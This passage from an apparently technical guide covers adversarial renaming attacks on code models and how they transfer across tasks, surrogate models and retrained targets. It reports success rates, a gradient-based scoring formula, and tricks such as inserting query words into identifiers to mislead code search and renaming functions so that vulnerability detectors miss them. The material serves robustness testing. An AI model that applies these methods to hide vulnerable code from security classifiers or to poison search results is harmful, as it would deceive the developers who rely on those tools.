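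One test covered five classifiers that approve or reject mortgage applications, and another covered a classifier that detects computer-generated domain names. None of the tests involved code language models. The table gives the success rate and the average number of edits per successful attack, with the mortgage results averaged over the five classifiers.

| Ranking method | Mortgage applications | Domain names |
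|---|---|---|
| Random order | 30%, 1.4 edits | 23%, 1.8 edits |
| Lookup table | 70%, 1.3 edits | 45%, 1.6 edits |
| Q-network | 76%, 1.9 edits | 70%, 2.6 edits |
| Testing every edit | 90%, 1.1 edits | 85%, 1.2 edits |

Testing every edit worked best and changed the inputs least. This is practical for a mortgage application, because the seven features that URET could change allow only 22 single edits. A function with ten variables and 30 possible names for each allows 300, so using a ranking to skip some tests could save more work on code.

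The Q-network beat the lookup table on average, but the table did better against two of the five mortgage classifiers. The network's lead on domain names is hard to interpret because the network trained on all the samples in the test set, while the table came from 500 training inputs. The network's 70% success rate therefore doesn't show how well it would rank edits for names it hadn't seen.

Whether the Q-network sped up the search depended on the target model. Against a random forest, which was slow to query, the search took 1.46 seconds per application when it tested every edit and 0.04 seconds with the Q-network. Against a single decision tree, testing every edit took 0.010 seconds and using the Q-network took 0.018, because running the network took longer than querying the target model. These times exclude training. By the same reasoning, a Q-network should save more time against a large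 language model than against a small classifier, if its rankings are good enough.

The public version of URET leaves out the Q-network ranking because it is proprietary. A tester who wants it has to build it, and could start with the lookup table as a baseline.

### When to combine learning with search

ITGen or GCGS without a warm-up is a sensible choice for a few hundred programs, because neither needs queries in advance. A warm-up is worth considering when the team has thousands of programs, the ordinary search takes many queries and the same names keep working. Keeping the search also lets the attack fall back on it when the first suggestion fails.

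A policy that needs no search can edit a program without querying the target model, so the tester needs only one query to check the result. GCGS averaged 46 to 835 queries per program even with its warm-up. It also needs a confidence score for each candidate to decide which renamings to combine, while a trained policy may need scores only during training. If the tester can make only one or two queries per program, or will see only labels at attack time, a policy is the better choice, provided its success rate without a search is acceptable.

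Preparing a combined attack doesn't necessarily take fewer queries than training a policy, since the GCGS warm-ups took between 1 million and 1.7 million queries. But a team that already runs searches can build a similar list without extra queries by saving the effect of every renaming it tests. HABITAT, the bandit-based attack by Li and Tang, reuses earlier successes in much this way. Results on later programs, though, then depend on which programs came first. To compare such an attack fairly with others, the team should build the list on separate programs and stop updating it before the test begins.

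## Testing transfer to other tasks, models and retrained models

A policy that took 200,000 queries to train is more useful if it also works on the next task or the next version of the target model. Papers often call this "transfer", but they use the word for three different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Three claims and how to test them

Sometimes "transfer" means only that a method works on several tasks when the tester rebuilds it for each one. To test this, the tester runs the whole attack on every task, including any training, and reports the success rate and number of training queries for each. Good results show that the method works on more than one kind of target, but not that a team can skip the training when it moves to a new task.

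Policy transfer is a stronger claim. It means that a policy trained on one task or model works on another without further training. The tester freezes the policy's weights, runs it on the new target, and compares it with an untrained copy and with a policy trained on the new target. Suppose the untrained copy succeeds on 25% of programs, the old policy on 32% and the new one on 40%. The old policy has then kept

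(32 − 25) / (40 − 25) = 47%

of the benefit of training. The untrained copy is an essential control, because a policy built on CodeBERT can suggest damaging names before it has learned anything about a target. Without that control, the whole 32% would look like transfer.

Example transfer means that an adversarial example built against one model also fools another. The tester saves the edited programs and runs the second model on both the originals and the edited versions. Only programs whose originals the second model handles correctly should count. If an attack produced 60 adversarial examples, and the second model handles 50 of the originals correctly but fails on the edited versions of 15 of those, the transfer rate is 30%. The control is a set of random edits of the same kind to the same 50 programs. If those cause ten failures, most of the 15 may have little to do with the attack on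 the first model.

Whether adversarial examples transfer matters most to a team that relies on several models. Li and Tang warn that an input that misleads one code model could get past security classifiers on other platforms, including newer ones built on large language models.

An attack policy can transfer to another model even if the adversarial examples it produces don't. The policy may have learned that renaming loop counters does the most damage, and this could hold for two models that are sensitive to different names. A search that takes its candidates from the policy could then succeed on both models, although few examples built for one would fool the other.

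### CARL and CodeAttack

CARL and CodeAttack both report results on several tasks, but neither builds an attack on one task and tests it on another.

*CodeAttack* uses the word "transferability" for its results across tasks and programming languages. The attack has no training stage and starts a new search for each program, so its attack on a translation model does not affect its attack on a summarisation model. The results therefore support only the claim that the method works when the tester reruns it for each task.

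CARL has a policy that could transfer. Chen and colleagues describe its results on summarisation, translation and repair, but they describe no test in which a policy trained for one of these tasks attacked another. As far as their review shows, CARL's results show only that the method can be rebuilt for each task. The review credits a different attack, the multi-objective search MOAA, with producing transferable examples.

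A tester who has trained a policy for each of three tasks could check policy transfer with few extra queries. Each policy would attack all three tasks, giving nine success rates, six of which measure transfer to a task the policy did not train on. With 1,000 programs per task and one query per edited program, those six tests would take 6,000 queries, compared with 600,000 to train the three policies at the invented rate of 200,000 each. The programs would have to be in a language that all three policies trained on, because otherwise a change of language could hide the effect of a change of task.

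### CloneGen's effect on detectors it did not train against

CloneGen's agent learned from TextLSTM alone, so any damage its edits did to ASTNN and TBCCD is transfer.

This is example transfer, because TextLSTM's output also determined when the agent stopped editing each program, and Zhang and colleagues then gave the finished programs to the other detectors. To test policy transfer, they would have had to freeze the agent and use the output of another detector, such as ASTNN, to determine when each attack had succeeded.

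The examples transferred much better to ASTNN than to TBCCD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TBCCD is more robust because it uses tokens as well as the syntax tree. Tokens alone can't be the reason, since TextLSTM uses only tokens and was the easiest to fool. The results include every program the agent edited, even those that didn't fool TextLSTM, so they don't give the usual transfer rate, which counts only successful examples.

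The researchers also tested four older clone detectors that use no machine learning. These found 0.1 to 9.9% of the clones after the agent's edits and 0.6 to 11.0% after random edits. The detectors fail on almost any combination of the fifteen transformations, so their low detection rates are very weak evidence that what the agent learned from TextLSTM transfers to them.

### Attacking through a shared encoder

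Many developers train private classifiers on top of the same few public encoders, such as CodeBERT. Outsiders can't see these classifiers, but they can study the encoders.

*Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code* presents CodeTAE, an attack for a tester who has the public encoder but no data from the target's task and no outputs from the target model. CodeTAE applies several kinds of semantics-preserving edits and uses a genetic algorithm to find new identifiers that make the examples more likely to transfer.

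Such an attack can work because the classifier receives only the encoder's vector for a program. If a renaming changes that vector a lot, the classifier's prediction may change, whatever its labels are. The developer's training usually changes the encoder too, so an edit that has a large effect on the public version may have a smaller one on the target. A team can check how much of the weakness remains by building adversarial examples on the public encoder and testing them on its own model.

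Transfer testing is the strictest form of black-box testing in this field, because the attack is complete before the target model receives any program. The tester still needs one query per example to learn whether the attack worked.

### From a small search model to a commercial one

In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured in detail how well adversarial examples transfer. They attacked embedding models for code search, which turn an English query and each piece of code into vectors and rank the code by its similarity to the query. The attack takes code that doesn't answer a query and renames its identifiers until a model ranks it highly.

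The attack builds its edits on CodeT5+, a surrogate with 110 million parameters, and it uses that model's gradients. It is therefore black-box only with respect to the final target. For each token t in an identifier, it scores every permitted replacement t′ as follows:

score(t′) = (e_t′ − e_t) · Σ gᵢ + 0.1 · max_q (e_q · e_t′)

Here e_t is the surrogate's vector for token t, and gᵢ is the gradient of the similarity score at the i-th place where the token occurs in that identifier. The first term estimates how much the replacement would raise the similarity. The second favours tokens close to a word q in the query. The attack renames each identifier consistently, makes five passes, and keeps the version whose surrogate similarity to the query is highest.

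Wang and colleagues tested 10,000 query-code pairs in Python and 10,000 in C++. The table gives the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 100. For comparison, the "gap" is how much more similar a query normally is to the right code than to the wrong code.

| Model | Python: rise | Python: gap | C++: rise | C++: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 38.86 | 33.55 | 26.60 | 27.11 |
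| OASIS | 18.15 | 21.40 | 13.10 | 31.19 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.25 | 39.82 | 24.66 | 48.27 |
| Voyage-code-3 (commercial) | 27.13 | 33.60 | 13.96 | 33.85 |

On Python, the edits closed 81 to 99% of the gap on the three models that the attack had not used. On C++, they closed only 41 to 51% of the gap on those models, though they closed almost all of it on the surrogate. Transfer therefore depends on the data as well as on the pair of models.

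The edits also worked when the queries were paraphrased. For the Python queries, the average rise on Voyage-code-3 was 25.23, slightly less than with the original wording.

In a separate test on 1,000 Python pairs, the transferred edits raised similarity on the commercial model Voyage-code-3 by 28.03 points, compared with 5.18 for CodeAttack, which queried the model directly. The transferred edits took about 1,000 calls to Voyage-code-3, while CodeAttack took 10.8 million.

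The difference in calls is partly specific to this experiment, because Wang and colleagues adapted CodeAttack to code search, where it made 10,800 calls per pair, far more than on its original tasks. The count for the transferred edits also excludes the work done on the surrogate, which took about eight hours on one GPU for 10,000 examples. Transferring edits is still good value for a tester who pays for each call to the target.

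CodeAttack's examples transferred too. Those built on Voyage-code-3 raised similarity by 7.1 points on CodeT5+, 8.8 on Nomic-embed-code and 5.6 on OASIS. This tests whether examples transfer, which *CodeAttack*'s own results across tasks do not.

### Why the search examples transferred

Most of the effect came from a simple weakness that the search models share: they rate code as more similar to a query when its identifiers contain words from that query. When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient term, the attack mostly inserted such words, and it still raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 35.35 points, 90% of the full attack's 39.25. With the gradient term but no preference for query words, the rise was only 22.68 points. A tester without access to any model's gradients could therefore find much of this weakness by renaming identifiers after words in the query.

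Large language models were also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro a description of a function and asked them to pick the matching function from a set of candidates. Replacing two of the wrong candidates with edited versions lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages.

The style of the new names affected how well the attack transferred to the language models. The attack normally keeps naming conventions such as underscores and internal capitals. Without that rule, similarity on the embedding models rose about as much, but the language models lost only 2 to 6 points of accuracy. Measuring embedding similarity alone would not have revealed this difference.

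A rise in similarity doesn't always put the wrong code first. In one test, the researchers edited 10% of the wrong candidates for each Python query, and the share of queries for which Voyage-code-3 ranked the right code first fell from 79.4% to 4.4%. The single right answer had to outrank about 50 edited candidates. A second test used one shared collection of 500 pieces of code, with one edited piece aimed at each of 20 queries.

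The researchers scored the second test by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position, expressed as a percentage. The score fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, but only by 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code and 11.9 on OASIS, where the right answer stayed in the top five as often as before. This test is closer to how a team would use a search tool, though its 20 queries are too few for a precise estimate.

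### Choosing a surrogate

The size of the surrogate can make a large difference. Sun and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 32-billion-parameter vulnerability detector, using three smaller models from the same family as surrogates. They used each surrogate's gradients to find a replacement name that worked across ten functions, then applied it unchanged to the 1,121 vulnerable functions that the target had detected.

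| Surrogate size | Functions that evaded the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 77 | 6.87% |
| 1.5 billion | 72 | 6.42% |
| 14 billion | 302 | 26.94% |

The results for the two small surrogates differ by five functions, which could easily be chance. Both surrogates may have contributed little, since random renaming succeeded on 7 to 30% of functions across the models in the same study. The 14-billion-parameter surrogate did about four times as well as either. That advantage is probably real, but how large it is remains uncertain, because each result comes from a single optimisation run and repeated runs against other models in the study had standard deviations of about 7 to 11 percentage points.

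Edits built on a larger surrogate do not always transfer better. In the code-search experiments, edits built on CodeT5+ raised Python similarity on Voyage-code-3 by 27.13 points, while edits built on OASIS, which has about 14 times as many parameters, raised it by 19.04. OASIS's developers trained it to resist misleading keywords, and it was harder to attack directly, which may have limited the edits the attack could find on it.

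Results on OASIS better predicted which examples would transfer. The rank correlation between the rise on the surrogate and the rise on Voyage-code-3 was 0.88 for OASIS and 0.60 for CodeT5+. A tester who can send the target only a few queries could build examples on CodeT5+, score them again on OASIS, and send only the most promising, although Wang and colleagues did not test this combination. A small trial with two or three surrogates is a better way to choose one than comparing parameter counts.

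### Retraining the target model

Testers can also measure transfer after adversarial training by checking whether attacks built on the old model still work on the retrained one. If the attacks fail, either the model has become robust or they no longer suit it.

Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the programs in the training data, added at most one edited version of each to that data, and retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. They tested the retrained models on adversarial examples that the original models had misclassified. CodeBERT classified 87.59% of ALERT's examples correctly, and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. The published "increase" of 87.59% is measured from zero, because the original CodeBERT had failed on every example in the test set.

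The retrained models did less well on examples from MHM, with 67.89% correct for CodeBERT and 75.93% for GraphCodeBERT. In this experiment, MHM used the same candidate names as ALERT and differed only in how it searched. Some of the new robustness therefore seems specific to the examples that ALERT's search tends to produce. On clone detection, GraphCodeBERT got only 48.28% of MHM's examples right, about the same as guessing between two labels, although MHM had fooled the old model on few programs in that test.

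Duan and colleagues compared training examples from different attacks. They split each test set in half, built training examples from one half, and kept successful attacks on the other half as a fixed test. The table shows the share of Strike's vulnerability-detection examples that the retrained models classified correctly, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack used for retraining | Correct on Strike's examples |
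|---|---|
| Strike | 68.62% |
| CODA | 55.36% |
| ALERT | 50.84% |

Models retrained on ALERT's examples were again close to guessing, because ALERT only renames and its examples contain no structural edits like Strike's. CODA does edit structure, but retraining on its examples helped only a little more. Retraining also only partly worked for summaries. Models retrained on BeamAttack's examples had an average BLEU-4 score of 10.48 on Strike's examples, where the score before retraining was zero by construction, compared with 19.69 on unedited programs.

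Neither Yang and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues compare these models with one retrained on extra unedited programs. The old adversarial examples were selected because a particular model failed on them, so any new training run could move the model's decision boundary and correct some of them. This comparison would show how much of the improvement came from the adversarial examples.

### CloneGen's retrained detectors

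Zhang and colleagues retrained the detectors on the original training data plus new edited programs from all four of CloneGen's methods, then tested them on the edited programs from the first experiment. On the agent's programs, F1 rose from 0.502 to 0.941 for TextLSTM and from 0.530 to 0.867 for ASTNN, but only from 0.863 to 0.872 for TBCCD.

Going by the published recall, 13.2% of the agent's clone pairs still evaded ASTNN after retraining. TBCCD missed 15.8%, up from 12.9% before retraining, though its F1 rose slightly because it raised fewer false alarms. Against the genetic algorithm, the same retraining raised TBCCD's F1 from 0.739 to 0.949, so an average over all the attacks would hide the lack of progress against the agent.

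Retraining also improved the detectors on programs from the simple baseline, which applies three kinds of edit wherever possible and was not used in retraining. TBCCD's F1 on this set rose from 0.860 to 0.964, and the other two detectors gained more. Retraining therefore helped against familiar kinds of edit in new combinations.

All these gains may be larger than they would be on new code. The training and test sets contained different edits of the same 52,000 programs, so a detector could have learned to recognise particular programs. Zhang and colleagues also tested the new version of TextLSTM on programs from an agent that had learned to fool the old version, and they don't describe retraining the agent against the new one.

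### Why the tester should search again

A fixed policy can fail against a retrained model that still has many weaknesses. Suppose a policy has learned to rename `buffer` to `queue`, and the developer retrains the target on the resulting examples. The model learns to answer correctly when the variable is named `queue`, but it may still rely on variable names. The fixed policy keeps proposing `queue` and fails. A search that tries 30 names could find that `ring` now works, and a policy trained against the new model could learn to propose it.

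Any success by the old policy still proves that the new model has a weakness. A failure is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the policy proposes only a small part of what the rules allow. Failures of saved examples are even weaker evidence, because those examples can't change.

Wang and colleagues measured how much results can differ between old adversarial examples and a fresh attack on the retrained model. They trained two versions of CodeT5+ to rank the right code above adversarial examples, one on adversarial examples alone and the other on ordinary search data as well. The table gives search quality as mean reciprocal rank, then the average rise in similarity from the old examples and from the fresh attack.

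| Version of CodeT5+ | Search quality | Rise from old examples | Rise from fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 39.90 | not applicable |
| Retrained on both kinds of data | 72.3 | 4.00 | 34.70 |
| Retrained on adversarial examples only | 34.1 | −22.70 | 7.14 |

Training on both kinds of data removed 90% of the problem when measured on the old examples, and it did not harm search quality. However, the fresh attack still produced a rise 87% as large as on the original model. Training on adversarial examples alone did protect the model, but it cut search quality by more than half.

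The fresh attack shows that the retrained model has weaknesses, but it used the model's gradients, so a black-box search might find fewer. The attack's edits also raised similarity by 22.61 points on Voyage-code-3, so a tester could find edits on one model and use them on another. For black-box renaming, *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* reports that RNNS remained efficient against defended models.

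The evaluations of ALERT, CloneGen and Strike all used fixed sets of edited programs. These evaluations are good evidence that retraining corrects many known failures, but they can't show how many adversarial examples a new attack would find. To measure that, the tester should run the same search on the original and retrained models, with the same query limit and the same programs. Both models should handle those programs correctly before any edits, because otherwise a change in ordinary accuracy could look like a change in robustness.

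A learned attack needs two tests on the new model, one with the old policy frozen and one after further training. If the old policy has settled on `queue`, restarting from an earlier checkpoint or adding an entropy bonus makes it easier to find new edits during further training.

This further training adds to the queries needed to use a policy on every release. In the invented example, a team that trains from scratch each time, using 200,000 queries, must attack 401 programs per release to break even. If continuing from a saved copy takes only 50,000 queries, it must attack 101. Before training again, the team can run the search on a sample of programs where the old policy fails. If the search also finds few successful attacks, the team can reasonably wait until the next release to train the policy again.
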